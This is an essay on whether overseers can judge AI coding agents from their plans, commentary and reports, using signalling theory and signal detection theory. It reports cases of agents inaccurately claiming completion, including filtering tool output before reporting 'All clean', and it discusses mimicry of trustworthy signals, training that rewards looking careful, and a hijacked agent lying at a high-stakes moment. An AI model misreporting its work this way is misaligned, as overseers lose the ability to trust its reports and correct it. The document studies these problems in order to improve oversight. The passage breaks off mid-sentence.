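# Whether people can judge an AI agent's trustworthiness from how it presents itself

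## What an overseer sees and what trustworthiness means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. The overseer is the person who decides whether to accept the agent's work, check it, correct it or stop the agent. Overseers rarely follow every step. They judge largely by the agent's self-presentation: its plan, running commentary, explanations, tone and closing report. The agent writes nearly all of that text. An agent that works badly, or one that an attacker has taken over, can write much the same text, so how much an overseer can learn from it is an open question. Psychologists had most of the vocabulary for this question before AI agents existed, because people have always had to guess how reliable others are.

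In a simple case, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and turns to other work. Twenty minutes later, the agent has changed four files and reports, "All tests pass." Tests are small programs that run the software and check that it behaves as it should. The developer can accept the change now or spend half an hour checking it further.

An agent's message can be true even when its work is wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared what coding agents claimed in real conversations with developers against records of what the agents had done. In one conversation, the user wanted changes added to a particular pull request, which is a proposal to add code to a project. The agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to the project's main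 copy, while the pull request drew on a contributor's own copy, so the changes had not reached the pull request. The user grew suspicious because the pull request still showed conflicts. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled.

A cue that the agent had not written alerted the user. A cue is any visible feature from which an overseer infers how trustworthy the agent is, and it helps to know who produced each cue.

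| What the developer can see | In the coding case | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The agent |
| Commentary | Remarks between steps, such as "Found the cause, fixing it now" | The agent |
| Tone | Confident, friendly or cautious wording | The agent |
| Trace | Reasoning and actions, step by step | Both: the agent writes the reasoning, the interface displays the actions |
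| Self-report | "All tests pass" | The agent |
| Changed code | The lines that differ from the earlier version | The agent wrote the lines, software computed the comparison |
| Action log | The commands that ran and their output | The surrounding software |

The last row is less independent of the agent than it looks, because the software records what happened but the agent chooses which commands to run and how much of their output to keep. In another case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran a linter, a tool that scans code for errors and untidy formatting, and filtered the output to keep only lines with the word "Checked". The one remaining line showed that the linter had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," but a later check found a formatting error.

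### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean three different things. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the agent actually does the task correctly, stays within its instructions and reports truthfully on what it did. Trust is the overseer's willingness to depend on the agent. Reliance is the act of depending on it, which in the coding case means accepting the change without looking further.

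Research on coding tools has often failed to distinguish these. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, reviewed how software researchers use the word "trust" and found that they rarely define it, and that some equate it with the rate at which developers accept generated code. That rate is a poor measure of trust because a developer with a deadline may accept a change they doubt, and a developer who thinks highly of the agent may still read every line of code that handles payments. Even *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), which separates trust from trustworthiness, describes trust as a "decision or disposition" to rely, using one term for both the attitude and the act.

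People's stated trust in AI does not always match how they act. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) note in their review of the psychology, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, that people often report trusting an AI system and then do not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. A questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of what people did, and neither can show whether the trust was deserved unless somebody also knows whether the work was right.

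Some philosophers would object to talk of trusting a machine, because they think trust requires a partner capable of goodwill, or at least of betrayal. On their view, people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that this may well be correct but doesn't settle how people actually treat AI systems. They cite an experiment in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The dispute matters very little to the developer, who has to choose between accepting the agent's work and checking it, whether this is called trust or reliance.

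### Ability, integrity and benevolence

According to the most influential model of trust in organisations, which Mayer and colleagues published in 1995, people judge whether someone deserves trust by three qualities. Ability is skill in the matter at hand, integrity is adherence to principles that the other person accepts, and benevolence is goodwill towards that person beyond any motive of profit. In 2004 Lee and See adapted these qualities to machines as performance, process and purpose.

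Ability is easy to define for a coding agent as whether its fixes work. Integrity can mean that the agent follows its instructions, for example by not deleting a failing test or editing files it was told to leave alone, and that its self-report matches the record. This definition doesn't require the agent to have a conscience. Benevolence is harder to define, and it is probably most useful to ask whose interests the agent's behaviour serves. An agent that agrees with the user's mistakes pleases the user but harms the project, and one that follows a malicious instruction hidden in a file serves whoever put it there.

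These qualities can vary separately in the same product. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 configurations of coding agents small projects in which a shortcut would look like finished work. The agents rarely took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and most configurations never did in 12 runs. In a second test, a user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Some agents never went along without mentioning the contradiction, while OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash each did so in all six replies. Six replies per agent is a small sample, and the exact ranking may not last, but agents that behaved well on the first test did not always behave well on the second.

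"All tests pass" is evidence of the agent's ability only if the agent ran the tests and reported the result truthfully. The developer who takes the message as evidence of ability has therefore already assumed the agent's integrity. Yang and colleagues make a related point from their cases, that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately or finish a task and misdescribe it.

### From cues to a judgement

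Mayer's model traces how perceived trustworthiness leads to behaviour, but it explains little about how the perception arises or how accurate it is. In *Towards Warranted Trust*, Schlicker and Langer (2021) proposed filling that gap with two older theories of how people judge one another, Egon Brunswik's lens model and David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), Schlicker, Baum and colleagues presented the full version, the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which sets out the process step by step.

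A system's actual trustworthiness depends on both its characteristics and the standards of the person judging it, so the same system can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. A novice might accept a diagnostic system with 85% accuracy, while an expert might require 95%. For a coding agent, the instructions supply much of the standard, though someone building a throwaway prototype will require less than someone who maintains a bank's software.

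Nobody can observe an agent's actual trustworthiness directly, only cues that reflect it more or less accurately. The overseer notices some of these cues, interprets and weighs them, and forms a perception of the agent's trustworthiness. This perception has three parts: how the agent seems to meet the standard, how it seems to fall short, and what the overseer still cannot tell. If the first part is large enough, the overseer is willing to trust the agent, and people who are generally more trusting need less of it. Whether an overseer who trusts the agent then relies on it depends on the stakes.

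Perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness only if the cues are relevant and available, and the overseer detects them and uses them correctly. An agent's report that "all tests pass" can fail any of these four conditions.

Relevance, or cue validity, is how strongly a cue correlates with actual trustworthiness. Passing tests can have low relevance. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark on which coding agents develop features over successive stages, agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed a set of hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Knowing that an agent's own tests had passed therefore raised the estimated chance of passing the hidden tests by only about two percentage points. It was even less informative right after a failed stage, when 24.5% of the stages that ended with passing self-tests were correct.

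Insisting on the project's own tests, which the agent did not write, helps less than a developer might hope. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 184 wrong submissions in which the agent's last test run had passed and its closing message claimed success. In 93 of them, the passing run was the project's existing suite. This count covers only failures, so it does not give the chance that work is right when the suite passes. Self-reports that admit trouble may be a better cue. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked agents' final reports against their recorded actions and found that the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. An agent gains little by inventing a failure, but a bad agent can claim success as easily as a good one, a difference that the theory of costly signals and mimicry addresses.

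A relevant cue helps only if the overseer can access it, and the maker of the interface largely decides that. Agents that run in the cloud often return a report or a pull request with no live trace. In *Week 14 · March 30* (2026), a page of release notes for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic announced that interactive sessions would no longer show summaries of the model's thinking unless the user changed a setting. By default, then, the developer who reads "All tests pass" does not see those summaries, which may or may not be a relevant cue.

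Detection fails when the cue is there and the overseer misses it. Tessl, a company that makes software for managing agent skills, described a change to Claude Code that replaced the list of files the agent had read with a count and moved the details behind a keyboard toggle. If the agent skipped an essential file, a developer who never presses the key will not find out. Overseers can also miss a decisive detail that is in plain view but small. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy" because a health check had succeeded, although the check's result listed an older version of the code.

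Finally, the overseer may see the right cue and draw the wrong conclusion. One agent in the same collection tested a plug-in against a stand-in for the real service. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plug-in should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Anyone who knew about the stand-in could have discounted the test if they understood what a stand-in leaves out. A developer whose last five changes went smoothly may also give those five far too much weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences with a system swayed lay people more than results from large-scale testing.

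The four conditions matter for design because each needs a different remedy when it fails. Showing the developer a fuller trace can fix a failure of availability, but it does not improve relevance, and it may well harm detection by surrounding the useful line with hundreds of others. To find out which condition has failed, researchers need to measure the two sides of the process separately, which they can do with a formula called the lens equation.

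A careful overseer can therefore also be wrong through no fault of their own. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate assessment, which matches the system's actual trustworthiness, from a justified one, which makes proper use of the available cues. Baltes and colleagues draw a similar distinction from philosophy. In their example, someone who trusts on the basis of performance reports has good grounds for trust, even if the reports are forgeries that greatly exaggerate the performance. Someone who trusts to the right degree by luck lacks such grounds. The forgery example is especially relevant to agents because an overseer gets most reports on an agent's performance from the agent itself.

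### Assessments that people pass on

The model's second level describes how people pass their assessments on to others. Each person who judges a system produces new cues for others, which Schlicker and colleagues call secondary cues. Primary cues come directly from the system. For example, a designer publishes accuracy figures, a certifier issues a label, a manager endorses the product, and a user tells a colleague that it works well. Secondary cues save effort, because few people have the time or expertise to test a system themselves. But a secondary cue reflects the standards of whoever produced it, which may differ from those of the person who receives it. It can also be mistaken, incomplete or deliberately deceptive, like the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

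Suppose the developer accepts the change after a glance at "All tests pass." A colleague sees the approval, assumes that somebody has read the code, and approves it too. The release manager sees two approvals. All three judgements rest on one sentence by the agent, though they look like three separate checks. Other agents can also be part of the chain, since an agent that resumes a long task often depends on notes from an earlier session. Yang and colleagues traced a small example in which an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the total had risen from six to 14, when it had risen to ten. The agent also had to correct the number in the project's status file, which took a separate pull request. The error came to light because the user asked about the jump.

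The self-report fits this scheme awkwardly. It is a primary cue because it comes from the system, but it assesses the system's work, as a reviewer would. An overseer who reads it as a reviewer's verdict mistakes it for an independent assessment.

### How well people judge other people

Researchers have long studied how well people judge others when the only evidence is what those others say about themselves. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, with no special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they leaned towards belief. Practice does not seem to help. Science News' *Lie defectives* reported that in the same researchers' later work, experienced judges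 did no better than inexperienced ones, and individuals differed little. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) considers one explanation, that people hold a false stereotype of how liars behave, which in the model's terms would be a failure to use cues correctly. The cues may also be too weak for anyone to use well. The 54% figure does not carry over directly to AI agents, because many false self-reports are closer to careless overstatement than to lies, and because a developer, unlike the judges in these studies, can open the action log or rerun the tests.

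## Theory of when a signal that can be faked is worth believing

An overseer who reads an AI agent's report that "All tests pass" is in much the same position as an employer reading a job application or a buyer listening to a used-car dealer. The other side knows more, usually benefits from being believed, and chooses what to show. Economists have studied such situations since the 1970s. They call the side with more information the sender and the side with less the receiver, and they ask when a receiver can learn anything from a message that a bad sender could also send.

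### Signals that cost more to fake

Spence (1973) gave the standard account of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling*. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and may not find out until long after hiring. The employer can see indices, such as age, which applicants cannot change, and signals, such as education, which they can. Spence asked when an employer can infer ability from education.

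In his example, workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2, whatever their education. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2, counting money, time and effort. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Every worker then gets either y* of education or none, since stopping short of y* or going beyond it adds cost without raising the wage.

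- A less productive worker goes without education if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.
- A more productive worker gets it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

Education therefore separates the two groups only if the threshold y* lies between 1 and 2. If the threshold is 1.5, a less productive worker nets 0.5 with education and a more productive worker nets 1.25, while either nets 1 without it. If the threshold is 0.8, everyone gets the education and the employer learns nothing from it, and if the threshold is 2.5, nobody gets it.

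The same reasoning applies to trust. Let B be what a sender gains when the receiver trusts it, and let c_r and c_u be what a reliable and an unreliable sender each give up to send the signal. The signal distinguishes reliable senders from unreliable ones only if c_r < B < c_u. Requiring senders to give up a lot isn't enough, because if both kinds give up the same amount, either both will send the signal or neither will.

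A signal that works can still be wasteful. If the two groups are equally large, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the education threshold at 1.5, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones net 1.25, so both groups are worse off than if nobody had signalled. Expensive certification for AI agents could be wasteful in the same way.

Running a test suite takes a coding agent the same computing time whether its fix is good or bad. Passing tests that someone else wrote is closer to a costly signal, because it is usually easier with a fix that works. But the difference in difficulty can be small, because a wrong fix can also pass a project's existing tests, as happened in the BOBA cases.

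### Messages that cost nothing

Most of an agent's self-presentation is what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender can vary freely and the receiver cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows some fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when the sender wants a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the receiver. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will reveal only a range in which the fact lies, and that the message is more informative the closer the two sides' interests are.

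Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), a set of MIT teaching slides, gives a version that is easy to put numbers into. The quality of a piece of work is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants to estimate it accurately, and the sender wants the estimate to be too high by an amount b. If the receiver took exact figures at face value, the sender would add b to each one, so only rougher reports can be honest. When b is 0.1, the sender can truthfully say "poor" for work below 0.3 and "good" for anything better. The receiver then estimates 0.15 after "poor" and 0.65 after "good". A sender whose work is worth exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to lie. When b is 0.05, three such grades are possible. Once b reaches 0.25, the receiver can learn nothing from the sender's report.

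If the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, full honesty is possible. There is always another possible outcome, which economists call babbling, where the receiver ignores the messages and the sender has no reason to make them informative. If the sender wants its work accepted regardless of quality, and the receiver can only accept or reject it, babbling is the only outcome. An agent rewarded in training only for approval would be close to this case.

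Even such a sender may be believable on some questions. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to sell one and doesn't care which. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and if the buyer believes the comparison, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, an agent that offers two fixes might rank them honestly even if its praise of both is uninformative. Wolitzky questions how robust this result is, because the seller is indifferent between the two messages, so even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could decide what it says.

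Cheap-talk theory also helps explain why agents' admissions of trouble in AgentSWE were more reliable than their claims of completion. If a sender wants to look better than it is but admits to the lowest quality, Wolitzky finds it natural for the receiver to believe the admission.

### When the sign itself may be a copy

"Trust in Signs" (2001), by the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta, applies signalling theory to the question of whom to trust. It distinguishes krypta, the hidden qualities that make someone trustworthy, such as honesty, from manifesta, the signs that others can observe (Beckert, *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*, 2005). People therefore face what Cook, in *Trust in Society*, calls a "secondary problem of trust", which is whether to trust the signs that a person is trustworthy. They have to settle it before they can settle the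 primary problem of whether to trust that person to do a particular thing.

Mimicry is the display of a trustworthy party's signs by someone who is not trustworthy. Bacharach and Gambetta adopt Spence's test, under which a sign is secure against mimicry if and only if displaying it is worthwhile for people with the hidden quality and not for opportunists. Opportunists are always tempted to mimic. In the simple trust game that Beckert uses, the person who receives trust gets 1 by honouring it, 2 by exploiting it and 0 if the other side refuses to trust, so honest and dishonest people both have reason to look trustworthy.

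Mimicry does not require intent to deceive. *Deception as Mimicry* treats deception as a form of mimicry that occurs among animals and perhaps even plants and bacteria, which have no intentions in the human sense. An unreliable agent can likewise produce the signs of a reliable one without meaning to mislead, because both learned to write from similar text.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much damage mimicry does. Suppose that 80% of agents are reliable, that 95% of the reliable ones write careful-sounding reports, and that 20% of the others do too. After reading a careful-sounding report, the overseer should put the chance that the agent is reliable at

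(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.76 / 0.80 = 95%.

If the unreliable agents learn to write such reports 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.76 / 0.95 = 80%, which was the overseer's estimate before reading the report.

| Unreliable agents that write careful-sounding reports | Chance the agent is reliable if the report sounds careful | Chance the agent is reliable if it does not |
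|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 20% |
| 50% | 88% | 29% |
| 95% | 80% | 80% |

The last column matters as well. At first a careless report is a strong warning, and mimicry destroys the warning along with the reassurance.

How much harm this does depends on the stakes. Suppose that accepting good work unchecked saves an hour, and accepting bad work adds L hours of repairs. If 95% of the work is good, skipping the check saves time on average as long as L is below 19. At 80%, it saves time only if L is below 4. An overseer who hasn't noticed the drop will keep accepting work as if the figure were still 95%. Out of 1,000 agents, the number of unreliable ones accepted because of a careful-sounding report rises from 40 to 190.

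Some real cues are already near the bottom row. The FeatureArc figures imply that agents' own tests passed at the end of about 77% of correct stages and about 70% of incorrect ones.

### Why a language model's prose is weak evidence

A clear and detailed report by a person is some evidence of competence, because someone who hasn't understood the work will usually struggle to describe it well. But a language model can write fluently about work it has done badly. It can also add "I may have missed some edge cases" as easily as leave it out, so modest wording is no harder to fake than confident wording. A thorough report takes slightly more computation than a short one, but the extra computation is the same for a reliable model as for an unreliable one. In Spence's terms, c_r equals c_u, so readers cannot use the prose to tell the two models apart.

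Training can make this worse. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. This rewards good work when the raters can tell which answer is right, but otherwise they are likely to favour whichever answer looks more careful, and the training then rewards looking careful. In the Bayes example, that would push the unreliable agents' 20% up towards 95%. Researchers have produced this effect in an experiment with human evaluators.

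Beckert sees a similar process in ordinary markets. As sellers realise which signs win trust, they invest more in displaying them, so buyers see more signs that are less useful for telling sellers apart. He also cites the economist Partha Dasgupta, who contradicts Spence's assumption by pointing out that a dishonest trader may be able to spend more on looking honest than an honest one. Beckert concludes that people cannot reach a decision by calculating from such signs. In his view, trust works as a "tranquilizer" that lets people go ahead despite a risk they cannot measure. That may describe how busy overseers behave, but it doesn't help them decide which reports to check.

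### What could keep the reports honest

These models leave out much of what keeps people honest. Spence limited his argument to senders who appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation. That describes job applicants, but not a coding agent that a developer uses every day. Cook describes the philosopher Russell Hardin's account of trust as "encapsulated interest", in which we trust someone because they have reason to take our interests into account, often to keep the relationship going. The company behind an agent has a similar reason, since it wants to keep its customers.

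Errors damage a reputation only if users discover them, though, and a false "All clean" may go unnoticed for months. The company bears that damage, so the agent's behaviour improves only if the company changes the agent. After a model update, users may also be relying on an earlier version's record.

A good record can even be part of the deception. In Ettinger and Jehiel's *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2016), people played a game of twenty rounds, one of which counted for more than the others. In each round a sender reported a fact, and the receiver acted on it and then learned whether the report was true. Some senders were people who gained when receivers made mistakes, and the others were machines that always told the truth. The human senders often told the truth until the important round and then lied, and they did this more often than standard theory predicts. An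 AI agent taken over by an attacker could likewise report routine changes accurately until it reaches the payment system, and then lie.

Cook summarises the sociologist Carol Heimer's argument that modern societies rely less on finding out who is trustworthy and more on limiting the harm when trust is misplaced, for instance through enforceable contracts and insurance. If a developer were legally liable for the damage that false reports cause, it would have a reason to prevent them, and customers would lose less when it failed. The penalty would have to be large enough to make up for the false reports that go undetected. If each false report brings the developer $1,000 of business and customers detect 5% of them, the penalty would have to exceed $20,000 per detected case to make false reporting unprofitable on average.

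More checking lowers that figure, and the checking may not have to be perfect. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry (2013)* models a contest in which mimics respond to how hard their targets try to catch them, and targets respond to how common mimicry is. If detection is moderately accurate, mimicry can stay quite low even when the stakes are very high. The amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics rather than on how much the mimics want to pass. An agent doesn't make this calculation during a task, but a developer could have a similar effect by testing the agent's reports and penalising false ones during training.

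An overseer might also ask a second agent. Wolitzky shows that when two senders know the same fact, and the receiver can respond to any disagreement with an outcome they both dislike, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth. Rejecting the work would be such an outcome if both agents wanted it accepted. However, this equilibrium only deters a sender from lying alone. If both agents wrongly say the work is fine, there is no disagreement to penalize, and two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake.

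Probably the most important objection is that an agent may have no motive to deceive. Cheap-talk theory assumes a sender that chooses its words for their effect. A language model might instead write hesitantly about a task that has gone badly simply because people write that way about such work. The overseer would then have an honest cue, even though hesitation is easy to fake. Economists have studied milder versions of this idea. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases between cheap talk, where lying carries no direct penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. Wolitzky notes that even a very small penalty for lying, or a small chance that the sender is simply honest, can help rule out less informative outcomes, provided that higher messages go with higher quality.

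Because of this objection, theory alone cannot settle the question. An agent's hesitation is useful if it is more common in bad work than in good, whatever causes it. But training for approval may remove this cue, because a rater who sees a hesitant answer beside a confident one may well prefer the confident one.

### The MATCH model

In older work, Chandrasekharan extended Bacharach and Gambetta's account of signs to trust among artificial agents. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, applied signalling theory to people who use AI systems. Their MATCH model describes how an AI model's qualities reach the user through cues and how the user forms a judgement from those cues. It predates today's agents and is a conceptual proposal rather than an experiment, but it usefully assigns much of the responsibility to interface designers.

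A system presents cues through three kinds of features, which Liao and Sundar call affordances. The first is the content the AI generates, such as a diagnosis or a piece of code. The second is transparency, which covers accuracy figures, explanations and documentation. The third is interaction, which includes the visual design, the choice of a chat format and the options for customising the system. Some of these cues affect trust even though they have nothing to do with how good the model is.

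Users process the cues in two ways. In systematic processing, they examine the information and reason about it. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb, such as "it can explain itself, so it must be competent" or "an authority approved it". People use rules of thumb when they lack the knowledge or motivation to reason through the information. Liao and Sundar don't regard this as a failing, since nobody can examine everything and some rules of thumb are well founded. They want designers to find out which rules their users apply and whether those rules hold for the system being judged.

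Liao and Sundar imagine an app that suggests diagnoses to patients and sends the diagnoses to their doctors. It explains each diagnosis by listing the symptoms that influenced it most. A doctor can compare the list with her own knowledge and spot a bad inference. The same list may mislead a patient, who cannot check it and may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Liao and Sundar would rather show the patient the doctor's ratings of the app's past suggestions. They also approve of showing the patient a certificate from the company's internal review board, which seems too lenient, because the company would be vouching for itself.

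They call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions:

- **Truthfulness:** the creator uses it without intent to deceive.
- **Relevance:** it reflects the model's ability, the intentions behind it or the soundness of its process.
- **Calibration:** it leads the intended users to trust the model about as much as they should.

A well-meaning designer can work on relevance and calibration, for example by making a sleek but irrelevant feature less prominent for new users. Truthfulness is harder, because a dishonest company will not follow the guidelines. Liao and Sundar therefore ask the whole industry to favour "expensive" cues, meaning cues that require real investment from a creator to present believably. They say an accuracy figure alone requires little investment, and that audit trails, outside endorsements, certification and comprehensive documentation require more. They also suggest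 independent tools that show users what a creator has played down or hidden.

They acknowledge that expensive cues put small companies at a disadvantage. A deeper problem, by Spence's condition, is that an expensive cue protects users only if it costs more for makers of untrustworthy systems. A rich company with a poor model can pay for an attractive explanation display more easily than a small company with a good one. An outside audit is better, as long as a poor model is more likely to fail it. Some cues have also become less expensive to produce since 2022. Careful documentation ranked as expensive because people had to spend time writing it, and a language model can now draft it in minutes.

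Agents also complicate the truthfulness condition. In MATCH, people at the company choose the cues, so the condition concerns their intentions. But a coding agent writes its own reports, and nobody at the company decided that it should write "All clean" after filtering out the output that mattered. The company's good intentions do not make such a report true, so a designer who wanted to meet the condition would have to compare the agent's reports with its action log.

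## How to test whether a cue tracks trustworthiness

The only way to know whether a cue such as hesitant wording goes with bad work more often than with good is to measure it. Most research on trust in AI has instead measured how much people say they trust a system. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject use questionnaires. In the most popular one, people rate twelve statements, such as "the system is dependable".

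A questionnaire can measure an attitude well. Scharowski and colleagues tested two trust questionnaires on 1,485 people, who watched a self-driving car or a chatbot behave in a trustworthy or an untrustworthy way. The newer questionnaire worked well. The popular one did so only after the researchers dropped some statements and scored trust and distrust separately. But no questionnaire can show which systems deserve trust. The researchers already knew that because they had chosen the systems to be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

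Suppose a new progress display raises users' average trust in a coding agent from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the change is an improvement or a danger, because that depends on whether users had underestimated or overestimated the agent.

Researchers also need a record of whether each output was correct or each agent was reliable. They can check code against hidden tests, exam answers against an answer key, and an agent's self-reports against its action log. They have to decide in advance what counts as success, for example whether a working fix counts if the agent made it by editing files it was told to leave alone.

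Judging an agent is a different skill from judging its outputs. A good track record may help a developer choose between two agents without helping her find the one bad change among twenty. Her trust can also match the agent's reliability without helping her decide which changes to accept. If an agent is right 80% of the time and she accepts a random 80% of its work, she makes the right decision 68% of the time. If she accepted everything, she would be right 80% of the time.

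In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) distinguish two errors: overtrust, which is relying on a system when it is wrong, and disuse, which is failing to rely on it when it is right. Making people warier in general reduces overtrust but increases disuse. A useful cue has to reduce one error without increasing the other as much.

### Telling right from wrong, or just accepting more

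Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates these two effects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

The theory assumes that each output leaves the overseer with an impression of how sound it is. Right outputs leave a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The overseer accepts whatever comes above some threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion means accepting more right outputs and more wrong ones, without getting any better at telling them apart. That ability is called sensitivity, or discrimination, and its usual measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

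d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the overseer cannot tell right from wrong. With a d′ of 1 and no bias either way, she would be correct about 69% of the time, and with a d′ of 2, about 84%.

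Bond and DePaulo's judges believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. On the FeatureArc figures, an overseer who accepted a coding agent's work exactly when the agent's own tests passed would have about the same d′.

Suppose people accept 80% of an agent's right outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. After the company redesigns the agent's interface, they accept 90% and 76%. For the old interface, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(60%) is 0.25, so d′ is 0.59. The table gives the remaining values, where accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct and false trust is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

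| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 60% | 76% |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy if half the outputs are right | 60% | 57% |
| Accuracy if 95% are right | 78% | 87% |
| False trust if half are right | 43% | 46% |
| False trust if 95% are right | 3.8% | 4.3% |

People using the new interface accept more outputs but are no better at telling right from wrong. With these acceptance rates, the new interface gives higher accuracy whenever more than about 62% of outputs are right. A company that tested it on a very good agent would see accuracy rise by nine points and might well announce that the redesign helps people judge the agent's work, while a laboratory that tested it on a balanced set would see accuracy fall and might conclude that the redesign confuses people. Both would be mistaking a change in criterion (how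 readily people accept outputs) for a change in sensitivity (how well they tell right from wrong).

Any accuracy figure therefore has to come with the base rate, meaning the share of outputs that are right to begin with. In this example, 87% is a poor score, since accepting everything unread would score 95%. Accuracy also treats accepting a bad output and rejecting a good one as equally bad. If accepting a bad output is more than about 12 times as harmful, which is plausible for code that handles payments, the new interface does more harm than good even when 95% of outputs are right.

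Accepting more of an agent's work is not always a mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from AI, finds that a neutral criterion is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that a readiness to accept works better when the AI is more accurate. An interface that nudges people towards accepting a very reliable agent's work may help them, but the nudge becomes a liability if it stays in place after the agent gets worse.

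Criterion shifts also appear in real data. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked another AI's restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. As the account of how the AI had reached its recommendation grew more elaborate, the checkers' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′, which measures their ability to tell flawed recommendations from correct ones, rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Accuracy fell because they rejected more of the correct recommendations, 60% instead of 39%, while still catching nearly every error. The checkers were models, so this isn't direct evidence about people, who may well shift toward accepting more. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that in research on human users, the standard measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can miss a shift in how much evidence people demand.

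d′ does rest on an assumption. The plain gap between the two acceptance rates in the example shrinks from 20 points to 14, and d′ stays level only because the theory assumes bell-shaped impressions with equal spread, on which a given shift moves fewer outputs near the ends of the scale. Researchers can test this by moving the criterion on purpose. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were written by AI, and some were told that the share of AI texts was 20%, 50% or 80%. If the theory fits, such a hint should change how readily a judge says "AI" but leave d′ alone. At a minimum, a study should report both acceptance rates, from which readers can work out whatever else they need.

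### What false trust measures

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use false trust to compare kinds of explanation. They define it as

false trust = (outputs judged correct that are wrong) / (all outputs judged correct).

An overseer would most like to know her false trust, the chance that an output she has just approved is bad. But false trust combines her discrimination, her criterion and the base rate. In the table, the same person with the same interface has a false trust of 43% or 3.8% depending only on how good the agent is. She can also lower it by being very strict. If half the outputs are right, someone who accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones has a false trust of only 20%, but she rejects four-fifths of the good work. Comparisons of false trust are fair only between groups that saw the same mix of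 right and wrong outputs, and even then they need to include d′ or the two acceptance rates.

### The lens equation

A low d′ shows that people are failing to tell good work from bad, but not why. The cues may be poor, or people may be misreading good ones. Brunswik's lens model, on which the Trustworthiness Assessment Model builds, includes an equation for separating these possibilities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, draws on both this model and signal detection theory.

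To use the equation, researchers might have a developer read 100 agent reports and rate from 0 to 100 how good she thinks each piece of work is. They measure the actual quality with hidden tests, and they record the cues in each report, such as its length, the number of tests it cites and whether it admits to a problem. Then they fit two formulas, each a weighted sum of the same cues. One predicts the actual quality and the other predicts the developer's ratings. The lens equation relates the two:

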